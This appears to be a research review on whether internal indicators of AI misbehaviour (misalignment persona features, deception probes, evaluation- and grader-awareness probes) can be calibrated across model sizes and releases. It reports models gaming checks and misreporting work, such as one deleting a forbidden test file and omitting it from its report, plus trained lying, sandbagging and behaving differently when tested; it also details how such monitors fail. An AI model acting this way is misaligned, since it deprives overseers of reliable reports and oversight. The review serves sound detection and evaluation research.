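Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used most of the protocol in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of correct or incorrect advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. Their behavioural measure was how often each model gave malicious, illegal or unethical answers to 44 unrelated prompts.

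The researchers searched an SAE's 2.1 million features for the 1,000 whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest usually fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

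The rise in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. However, they report that one misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant features.

The feature sometimes became more active before the behaviour appeared. When the team mixed correct and incorrect training data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature was already substantially more active at 5% incorrect data, where the misalignment score was still 0%. A calibration curve fitted to that score would convert a range of feature readings to 0%, and the early warning would be lost.

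One reason for such a gap is that the anchor is too narrow. The feature was also more active in a model that the researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This model scored 0% on the 44 prompts but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

The effect of steering also depends on the feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Harmful fine-tuning can also weaken useful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models, and strengthening that feature reduced the misalignment score below 1%.

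This is strong evidence for an indicator within one model and its fine-tuned versions. It doesn't show whether the indicator can be compared across model sizes, because all these versions share GPT-4o's coordinates. The researchers also note that they were looking for a known misbehaviour that was easy to elicit and detect.

Drake and Eberstadt used open models, which let them move a direction from one model to another. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (2026), they built a persona direction from one model's misaligned and aligned answers, then added it to another Qwen2.5-32B model that shared only its pretraining with the source. Because of the shared pretraining, they needed no map between the two models.

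With the transplanted direction, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, or about 23 against 9 in a sample of 800. In a single run, the persona direction gave 3.55% and a sentiment direction of the same length gave 0.38%, so the effect is small but specific. The 2.83% is an average over three fine-tuning runs and excludes a fourth that produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

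The reverse test had a larger effect. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. The persona direction therefore accounts for about half of the misaligned answers. Removing a persona direction taken from insecure-code training did not get rid of the model's misalignment, so even closely related misbehaviours can need separate indicators.

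Drake and Eberstadt also found that a model can represent the persona without readily expressing it. A classifier could detect the persona in the base model, before instruction tuning, with an AUROC of about 0.89. But steering the base model along the persona direction mostly made its text incoherent rather than misaligned. A calibration curve from the instruction-tuned model would therefore probably overstate the base model's misbehaviour, even though the two have the same size and architecture.

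### Lie detectors on models of different sizes

Several studies have tested whether lies become easier to detect as models grow. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70 to 80% in those above 7 billion. It exceeded 90% in the reasoning versions of the larger models.

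Wu and Wei found a similar trend for true and false statements in five model families. Each doubling of model size multiplied the probe's error by 0.76 to 0.93, depending on the family. However, their labels record whether a statement in the prompt is false, not whether the model is lying, and probes may score better on larger models because those models know more facts. Better probe scores in either study therefore don't imply that larger models lie more often.

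The most informative study so far is *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. They began with 31 open models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and prompted them to lie about trivia that they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Four kinds of detector all worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of underperforming in mathematics. The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

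| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of this collapse comes from poor calibration. The probe on the answer still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.75), but its threshold no longer suited the models. The researchers had set it to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. If it also flagged 1% of honest answers in the test, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of lies. With normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so calibrating on each model's own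 lies could recover some of the loss, but not most of it.

Thresholds can also distort published results. When Cooney and colleagues replicated an earlier study that reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, they found a discrepancy in its threshold code. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

Training seems to have caused the drop for the probe on the reply to "did you lie?". This probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the researchers used prompts to give models the same secret about the user's gender. The other two did poorly even with prompts, so they may never have detected this kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues did not test trained lies across a range of model sizes, so their results don't show whether the upward trend holds for these lies.

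A probe's training data can create a false trend with model size. In 2026, Kumar tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes were almost perfect on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed, and this failure seemed worse in larger models. Probes trained on varied styles reached average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, and the narrow training data turned out to have caused the apparent decline with size.

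### The anchor depends on the test set

A behavioural rate is specific to the prompts and the judge used to measure it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, measured lying in 12 settings and found that the setting mattered more than model size. Every model lied in more than 76% of cases when encouraged to hide its abilities, but in less than about 32% when tested on whether it would agree with a mistaken user.

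Model size had no consistent effect on lying. GPT-OSS-120B lied more often than GPT-OSS-20B (41.7% compared with 25.6%), while Qwen3-235B lied slightly less often than an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (20.1% compared with 23.8%). From 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, lying fell in some settings, but the rate of false explanations for an answer rose from 51% to 78%.

The mix of settings can therefore determine whether the overall rate rises or falls. Suppose the rate in a second setting falls from 30% to 20% between the same two sizes. If false explanations make up half of the test, the overall rate rises from 40.5% to 49%. If they make up a tenth, it falls from 32.1% to 25.8%. A team should report each setting separately and choose the mix before looking at the results.

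Labels are also uncertain. About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when a GPT-5 judge reviewed them with full information. The original labels counted a change of answer as sycophancy whenever the new answer agreed with the user, but many of these changes may have been random. If small models change their answers at random more often than large ones, this error alone would create a trend across model sizes.

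The prompt format and the choice of denominator also affect the rate of misaligned answers. One of Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time with a plain-text template and 2.1% of the time with its usual chat template. In their replication of an earlier experiment, 4.8% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 6.6% of coherent answers.

The anchor must also match the kind of deception the indicator is meant to detect. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) found that different kinds of deception need different probes. Hopkins and colleagues found the same with Gemma models fine-tuned to classify their own answers as lies or truths. These models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

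### When behaviour cannot be trusted

Safety teams want internal indicators mainly for situations where behaviour is misleading, but calibrating them relies on behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that several proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient on their own.

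This problem can make models look safer as they get better at concealing deception. In the invented example, a score of 0.9 in the large model corresponded to a deception rate of 10%. Suppose the true rate is 30%, but the judge catches only a third of the large model's lies because they are more skilful. The other two-thirds are counted as honest answers with high scores, which lowers the calibration curve. If the judge catches all of the small model's lies, a small-model score that also calibrates to 10% will appear to carry the same risk, even though the large model lies three times as often.

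Researchers can train models to have a known hidden trait, so that the labels don't depend on catching a lie. But a model trained to give false answers may have come to believe them, or may have learned to give them automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

The researchers checked that the hidden belief in their own models affected other tasks. For example, a model that secretly believed the user was female should choose feminine word forms when translating the user's sentence into French. The two base models showed the intended belief about gender in 60% and 78% of new situations. The models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

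This is better evidence than false answers alone, but it is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test includes only lies that some method can detect. The researchers verified the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, which gave an advantage to a judge that also read it. That judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. A model whose written reasoning also concealed its deception would have failed the verification and been excluded. Deception that arises in ordinary training may also look different inside the model from deception that researchers install deliberately.

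Causal tests avoid part of the labelling problem. Researchers check whether an intervention changes a model's behaviour, so they don't need to know which of its ordinary answers were lies. Developers can run these tests on their own models before release. A successful intervention shows that changing a direction can change behaviour, but it doesn't show whether that direction is active when the model deceives unprompted. The tests also rely on effects that are visible in the output, and a model can represent something without acting on it, which also complicates claims about evaluation awareness.

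Interventions can even have opposite effects during and after training. Drake and Eberstadt roughly halved their finished model's misaligned answers by removing the persona direction. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random directions left the rate at or below the starting level. They suggest that training compensated by increasing the model's reliance on the persona. A developer therefore can't assume that an indicator validated in a finished model will behave the same way when used in training.

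The remaining reply is to test the indicator on real incidents that played no part in the calibration. A team would freeze the curve and threshold, wait until someone discovers a deception by other means, such as server logs or an investigation, and then check the indicator's reading at the time of the deception. This is the most realistic test, but incidents are scarce. Catching 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%. The sample would also include only discovered deceptions, and the undiscovered ones may be the hardest for the indicator to catch.

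## Worked case on whether evaluation awareness grows with model size

Two papers used almost the same probe to study whether larger models distinguish tests from ordinary use more strongly, and they reached conflicting results. In September 2025, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary and colleagues, reported that the distinction grows as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In June 2026, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, by Manek, found no such power law in 11 models.

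### What the two studies measured

Both studies follow a method that Nguyen and colleagues had developed on a single 70-billion-parameter model:

1. Give the model 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no.
2. At each layer, use the mean difference between the two answers' activations as the probe's direction.
3. Run the model on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and average the reading over each prompt's tokens.
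4. Calculate the AUROC at every layer and report the best one.

Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
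| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

The probe scores fall with size in Gemma 2 and go up and down in Qwen 2.5. In both families the best layer tends to move from late to early as models grow, which Manek considers the main finding.

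The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that evaluation awareness does not rise with size in Qwen 2.5, but they left that family out of their main analysis. Their other families were Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, none of which Manek tested.

### Searching the layers

Neither paper reports how high the best layer would score by luck, so the following estimate is my own. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of

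√((200 + 200 + 1) / (12 × 200 × 200)) = 0.029.

Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers. If their scores were independent and due only to chance, the highest would average about 0.56, or 0.57 if reversed scores also count, and it would exceed 0.59 about one time in 20. The model's actual score of 0.586 is therefore close to what chance could produce. Correlation between layers lowers these figures, and the other ten scores are too high to explain this way.

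*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reanalysed the files that both studies released. Subtracting the estimated gain from searching layers lowered the correlation between score and size in Chaudhary and colleagues' data only from 0.600 to 0.561, so their trend doesn't come mainly from larger models having more layers. But the strength of the trend is uncertain. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.85, even if one treats models from the same family as independent. Noël also found two released score files in which layers and test items seem to have been swapped. Whether the published relationship with size is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is right.

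Directions with no consistent meaning can score as well as the published ones, which is a bigger problem than luck in the choice of layer. Noël produced such directions for four Qwen 2.5 models by taking the contrastive questions and randomly swapping the two answers within each pair. These directions reached 70 to 116% of Manek's published scores, measured as distance from 0.5. For the 7B model, the published distance was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.203 with one prompt format and 0.220 with another.

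They score so well because the two groups of test prompts differ in almost everything. The prompts labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions, and the others are real users' requests. A classifier that only counts words tells them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Let δ be the difference between the groups' average activations and T the total variance within the groups. Along a random direction in d dimensions, the expected squared gap is |δ|²/d and the expected variance is T/d. The d cancels, leaving a typical squared separation of

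|δ|² / T.

If the groups differ enough overall, almost any direction will separate them somewhat. In Noël's measurements, arbitrary directions averaged about 0.60 at a single layer, and picking the best layer raises that further.

### Ignoring the sign

Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the distance between AUROC and 0.5, so a score of 0.25 counts as much as 0.75. But a score of 0.25 means that the direction meant to indicate a test points towards ordinary requests instead, which is evidence that it doesn't represent tests.

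Ignoring whether a probe scores above or below chance can change a trend. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* lists the scores of a similar probe at every layer. The highest score is 0.70 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.73 for the larger Phi-3-Medium, a rise of 0.03. But Phi-3-Medium's lowest score is 0.22, which is 0.28 below chance. If layers were compared only by their distance from chance, the rise would be 0.08, and the larger model's best layer would be one where the probe gets the prompts backwards.

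### Too few sizes

Chaudhary and colleagues name only ten models outside Qwen: five from Gemma 3, two each from Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one from GPT-OSS. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a curve, and they describe its largest model as an outlier. A power law also cannot continue indefinitely here, because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5. That makes it a poor basis for forecasting deceptive behaviour in larger models, which the paper suggests it could do.

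Manek's six Qwen sizes are a better sample, but they can't rule out growth either. I fitted a straight line to the six scores against the logarithm of model size. The score changes by −0.008 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to +0.08, so the true trend could be a fairly steep decline or rise.

The dip at 7B, the main reason the Qwen curve looks irregular, is also fragile. When Noël rebuilt that model's probe, the new probe scored about 0.74 or 0.76 instead of 0.69.

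### Leaving out Qwen

Chaudhary and colleagues said they excluded Qwen because its scores were unusual and because of reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. But those reports were about mathematics benchmarks. Excluding a model family partly because it doesn't follow the trend also makes the trend look more general than it is.

Manek tested for contamination by giving each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions from the relevant dataset and comparing its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low for all 11 models (0.114 to 0.158, where 1 is a perfect match) and no higher for Qwen than for the others. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, though Qwen's training data may still have included a lot of text about AI testing in general. It would have been better to report the trend with and without Qwen.

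### Chat templates and other unstated choices

Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates (the markers around each turn) on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two. Using the default is reasonable, but each model family has its own default template, so comparisons between families also include differences between templates.

Manek's released notebook contains two prompt formats but doesn't record which one produced the published scores. Of the four Qwen models that Noël checked, one scored at least two standard deviations above the meaningless directions with the first format, and two different models did with the second.

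Noël also tried 12 implementations of the method, all consistent with the published description. Choices such as whether to drop blank tokens or how to encode line breaks accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor.

### A direction from one token, read at all of them

Manek builds the direction at the answer token ("A" or "B") but averages its readings over all the tokens of a different prompt. A direction that separates yes from no at the end of a question may be meaningless in the middle of a request for a lecture. Manek acknowledges that the sign of the resulting score has no natural interpretation.

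The early peak in Qwen 2.5 14B shows how serious this can be. It occurs at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of 48 layers, and Manek reads activations before each layer's attention step. At that point, each token's activation is only its embedding, the fixed list of numbers the model assigns to it in any context. The answer tokens are "A" and "B", so subtracting one average from the other can give only a multiple of the embedding of "A" minus the embedding of "B". That direction contains no information about tests, yet it scored 0.754, presumably by detecting the vocabulary of multiple-choice questions.

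This argument assumes that Manek's code counts layers from 1, as the paper states. If it counts from 0, the activations have passed through one layer, and the direction could contain a little more information. Either way, an early peak is weak evidence that larger models recognise tests sooner.

The best layer also moved when Noël resampled the test prompts, ranging across 26% of the layers in a typical model and 83% in the worst case. The depth of the signal may still shift with model size, but the position of a single best layer is too imprecise to show it.

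### Later replications

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* applied the same kind of probe to about 35 open models. For Llama 3.2, it nearly reproduced Manek's scores, with 0.860 at 1B and 0.696 at 3B. For Gemma 2, scores rose from 2B to 9B (0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-tuned versions), whereas Manek's fell. The best layer in the 9B model was layer 4, but Manek's was the next-to-last layer. In Qwen3 14B, switching on reasoning mode moved the best layer from 33 to 6 but changed the AUROC by only 0.012.

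The replication at first seems to support Chaudhary and colleagues on Gemma 3, the family they sampled best.

| Gemma 3 version and test prompts | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, original prompts | 0.680 | 0.755 | 0.810 |
| Base, original prompts | 0.761 | 0.772 | 0.696 |
| Instruction-tuned, format-controlled prompts | 0.745 | 0.673 | 0.728 |

The rise disappears in the base models, and also when a prompt's format no longer indicates whether it is a test. The format-controlled prompts come from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), which varies a prompt's purpose and format separately, so some ordinary requests look like benchmark questions and some test items look like conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on typical benchmark and chat prompts classified 94.5% of the ordinary requests in benchmark format as tests. Training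 on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced this to 7.2%.

The wording of the contrast matters as much as the test prompts. Noël wrote six descriptions telling a model that it was being tested and six telling it that it was in ordinary use, then built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. The table gives the distance from 0.5 in Qwen 2.5 for three pairs that share the same test description, tasks and scoring prompts.

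| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report growth using the first description and decline using the third. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. The slopes were similar when Noël calculated them on separate halves of the scoring prompts, so they come from the wording rather than random noise in the prompts. Both signs also appeared in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, where 67% and 83% of the correlations were positive. These majorities are slight evidence of growth, but they don't justify drawing a conclusion from a single wording.

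The same experiment weakens the case for excluding Qwen. Contamination is a property of the model, so its effect should show up with any wording, but the small Qwen models outscored the large ones with exactly half of the 36 pairs.

Tests on larger models have not settled whether evaluation awareness grows with size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a different probe and different test prompts on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 on at least one layer of each model, but the study included no more than two sizes from any model family. The 70-billion-parameter Llama remains the largest model in any of these probe studies.

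### Probes against behaviour

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest probe score in Manek's study, 0.873, but was right only 50.8% of the time when asked whether a prompt came from a test. That figure excludes the 40% of prompts to which it gave no usable answer. Gemma 2 2B, with a probe score of 0.756, was right 77% of the time. Across the 11 models, I calculate a correlation of −0.09 between probe score and accuracy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found a similar rank correlation, −0.11, using a different behavioural test.

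Part of the gap could come from comparing AUROC with accuracy. A model that always answers "evaluation" is right half the time, even if it is more confident about the real tests. But the mismatch also appears within models. Heidari and colleagues compared probe readings with a judge's rating of how clearly the model's response mentioned being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was no better than for random directions.

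Behaviour gives somewhat better evidence of growth than the probes do. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, models' ability to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use rose by about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning made at least as much difference, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. On prompts that separate format from purpose, the best model reached only 0.622. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 recent models, and the newest model scored highest in each closed family. These results are evidence of progress over time but provide little evidence about size, which closed developers rarely publish.

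### What both studies support

Both studies support the claim that most open models have a layer whose activations separate this dataset's test prompts from its ordinary requests. No single curve fits every model family in either study, since Qwen 2.5's scores don't rise with model size. Both studies found the best score for Qwen 2.5 32B at about the second layer, where the model has processed little beyond individual words.

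Neither study establishes whether internal evaluation awareness grows, shrinks or stays level with size. Chaudhary and colleagues found a positive correlation, but on prompts that differ in wording and format. Manek has good grounds for rejecting a universal law but tested too few models to rule out gradual growth. I expect some growth in the ability to recognise tests, mainly because of the behavioural results; the probe scores add almost nothing to that expectation.

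### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine five things:

1. **Models.** Test at least three families with six sizes each, spread evenly over a hundredfold range, including models above 70 billion parameters. Within a family, every size should have the same training data and method. Test base and instruction-tuned versions separately.
2. **Contrasts.** Build directions from at least ten descriptions of a test and ten of ordinary use, in every combination, with identical tasks.
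3. **Test prompts.** Use 1,000 tests and 1,000 ordinary requests, with the same mix of formats in each group. This lowers the chance standard deviation of AUROC from 0.029 to 0.013. Each group should draw on several datasets, because all of Devbunova's conversational tests came from one, which a probe could learn to recognise. A classifier that counts words should score close to 0.5 before the researchers use the prompts on any model.
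4. **Scores.** Build and read the direction at the same token position, fix its sign in advance and choose the layer on separate prompts. Subtract the score that directions with randomly swapped labels get from the same procedure. Repeat everything with each model's own chat template and with plain text.
5. **Behaviour.** Ask each model whether a prompt is a test, and calculate an AUROC from the probabilities it gives to the two answers. This avoids unusable answers and puts behaviour on the same scale as the probe.

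The number of contrasts comes from Noël's formula for reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

Here M is the variance between models, W the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I the corresponding variance for test prompts, and R the remainder; k is the number of wordings and n the number of sets of prompts. In Qwen 2.5, W was 13.4 times as large as I. Reliability with one wording was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. In OLMo-2, where the models differed more, ten wordings would be enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.80. Ten is therefore a minimum, and an analysis that treats the two halves of each contrast separately puts the requirement at 56 descriptions of a test.

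The main result would be the average change in score per tenfold increase in size within a family. If the scores scatter around the trend as much as Manek's Qwen scores do, 18 models would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03. An interval entirely above zero, with most wordings agreeing, would support the claim that evaluation awareness grows with size. An interval entirely below 0.05 would rule out growth as fast as the 0.07 seen in behaviour. If the sign still changed from one wording to another, the probes would not be measuring a single property whose growth could be estimated.

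## What developers report about model internals and what a comparable report needs

Outside researchers can run such an experiment on open models, but seldom on the most capable models, because developers keep most of those closed. For closed models, they depend on system cards, in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Four system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 show how hard it is to follow a measurement of a model's internals from one release to the next. They cover Claude Mythos Preview (April), Claude Mythos 5 (June), Claude Sonnet 5 (June) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September). Such cards can at best show how a measurement changes over time, not how it changes with model size.

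### Grader awareness from April to September

During training, a program or another model grades much of a model's work. Grader awareness is the model's internal representation of that grader. It matters for safety because a model that has learned to get high grades may behave differently when its work isn't graded.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls unspoken grader awareness a rare phenomenon and describes two cases. In one, the task forbade macros, but the model used them and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". In the other, the instructions forbade modifying test files, but the model deleted one and left the deletion out of its report. It did not mention grading in either case. The evidence of grader awareness came from an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe single activations in words. In the second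 case, a hypothetical grader appeared in the descriptions for about 10% of tokens. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness influenced the model's behaviour.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 described unspoken grader awareness as prevalent in some coding environments. This time the researchers measured it systematically:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's part of each transcript.
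2. Describe their activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which also turns activations into short texts.
3. Have a language model judge whether each description shows awareness of a grader.
4. Have a Claude model look at the context, decide whether the transcript as a whole counts, and decide whether the model only represents the grader or tries to exploit it.

The change from "rare" in the April card to "prevalent" in the June card doesn't show that grader awareness rose sharply in two months. Anthropic described individual cases in April but sampled whole environments in June, so the June search would have found more even in an unchanged model. The June analysis also used a version of the model that differed from the released one in ways Anthropic considers important.

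The number of tokens sampled per transcript also affects how much awareness a team reports. If an NLA wrongly mentions a grader on 1% of tokens, about 40% of transcripts would contain at least one false mention at 50 tokens per transcript, and about 95% would at 300. The final check removes some of these errors, but a team that sampled more tokens would still tend to report more awareness.

The June card contains one real series, which follows a single model through training. In environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, both kinds of awareness rose from snapshot to snapshot, as did flags from a separate monitor that searched the model's written reasoning for references to instructions that didn't exist. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA, but it doesn't use activations, so the matching trend makes the rise more credible.

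Anthropic also tested whether grader awareness affects behaviour. Steering against it made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. The reward for such behaviour also fell. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use reduced these habits too, but the NLA measure of grader awareness fell only modestly. Grader awareness therefore contributes to these habits, but a change in them doesn't reliably show how much the awareness has changed.

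Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists the modelling of a hidden test or grader as one of ten patterns in the model's internals, but again gives no rate. The researchers applied an NLA to transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and took all the activations from an early snapshot. In one of the two examples they describe in detail, the model spent many simulated months supporting a dependent user and behaved well, while the NLA's output described the conversation as a graded exercise. A rate calculated from these transcripts would be a poor estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers selected them for being unusual.

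Anthropic considers the ten patterns consistent with earlier models. That may be right, but the list would be the same even if one of the patterns had become ten times as common. The evidence on grader awareness over five months consists of two cases, a systematic measurement on a different version of the model, and an entry in a list.

The choice of tool could also have hidden grader awareness entirely. Anthropic looked for it with SAEs in both April and June and found no usable feature. It suspects that the dictionaries were too small or, in June, that its procedure for interpreting features was inadequate.

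### Four measurements of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness has a longer record, mostly from automated audits in which another AI model, the investigator, invents scenarios and plays the user or the environment. Anthropic compares these audits with real sessions in which its staff use the coding tool Claude Code.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
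| Tool | Verbaliser; one probe | NLA; three probes | Three probes | NLA |
| Where it reads | The token just before each model turn (verbaliser) | 300 tokens from the model's turns | 300 tokens from the model's turns | Flagged transcripts, early snapshot |
| Main result | Awareness in 7.6% of audit turns and about 0.3% of real turns | High in audits; lowest in those built from real sessions | Audits without a real coding environment are the easiest to recognise | Appears among ten patterns |
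| Behavioural check | Steering at strength 0.1 | Steering at strength 0.01; a follow-up question | A follow-up question | Case studies |
| Comparison with earlier models | Misbehaviour under steering against two models' ordinary rates | No sign of a dramatic increase | Mythos 5, with changes in method | "Consistent" with prior models |

The April contrast between audits and real use is fairly strong. Seven of about 2,700 real turns showed awareness, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5% if the turns are independent. Chance can't explain the gap between that and the 7.6% in audits. But the audits involve higher stakes than most coding sessions, and Anthropic notes that real high-stakes use might produce more awareness too.

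The 7.6% figure is for single turns, and the rate depends heavily on the unit of counting. In the same audits, about 29% of conversations contained at least some unspoken awareness, as did more than half of the full investigations, each of which can include several conversations. A developer could publish any of these numbers for the same model.

This makes it easy to compare the wrong figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports spoken evaluation awareness, meaning that the model mentions a test, in about 6% of audit transcripts. The 7.6% figure for Mythos Preview is not comparable because it counts turns, not transcripts, and includes unspoken awareness. Comparing the two would give the impression of a slight decline, but when measured the same way, spoken awareness was significantly higher in Sonnet 5 than in its predecessors.

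Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 come closest to forming a series, because Anthropic built their probes from the same three contrasts. The first compares a sentence about an AI being tested with one about an AI having a conversation, the second compares prompts that mention monitoring with prompts that do not, and the third compares an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that does not. The two models were about equally aware of being in an audit as measured by the probes, but Sonnet 5 was less aware as measured by a follow-up question asking each model to rate how likely the transcript was to be a test.

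Three changes between the two cards make this comparison uncertain:

- **Scoring.** For Mythos 5, Anthropic divided each probe's score by its spread in real sessions before averaging. For Sonnet 5, it averaged the signed scores. If one probe's scores vary ten times as much as the others', it dominates a plain average, which can change the AUROC.
- **The investigator.** Mythos 5 audited itself, while Mythos Preview audited Sonnet 5. An investigator that writes more realistic scenarios makes the audited model look less aware.
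- **The real transcripts.** For audits built from real sessions, Anthropic compared Sonnet 5's readings with readings on the original sessions, which Sonnet 5 had not written. Those sessions scored higher on the probes than Sonnet 5's own coding sessions did, but lower on the follow-up question. The choice of comparison therefore pushed the two measures in opposite directions.

Anthropic states most of these choices, which is why a reader can find the problem. But it doesn't name a layer in the passages that define the probes, so an outsider couldn't repeat the measurement on another model.

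The measures also disagree within a single model. In Mythos 5, the NLA scores, probe scores and follow-up ratings had only small positive correlations across audit transcripts. All three separated audits from real use and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, so each probably detects something real. But many scenarios were easy to distinguish from real use with the NLA but hard with the probes, and few showed the reverse. Anthropic suggests the measures may capture different kinds of awareness or may be noisy. In either case, a trend in one may not appear in the others.

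### Steering results that look like a trend

Anthropic tested how much evaluation awareness influenced behaviour by steering against it in both Mythos models. In Mythos Preview, all three steering directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced spoken awareness. In Mythos 5, only the direction for behaving differently when observed clearly did both. A natural reading is that evaluation awareness had less influence on the newer model.

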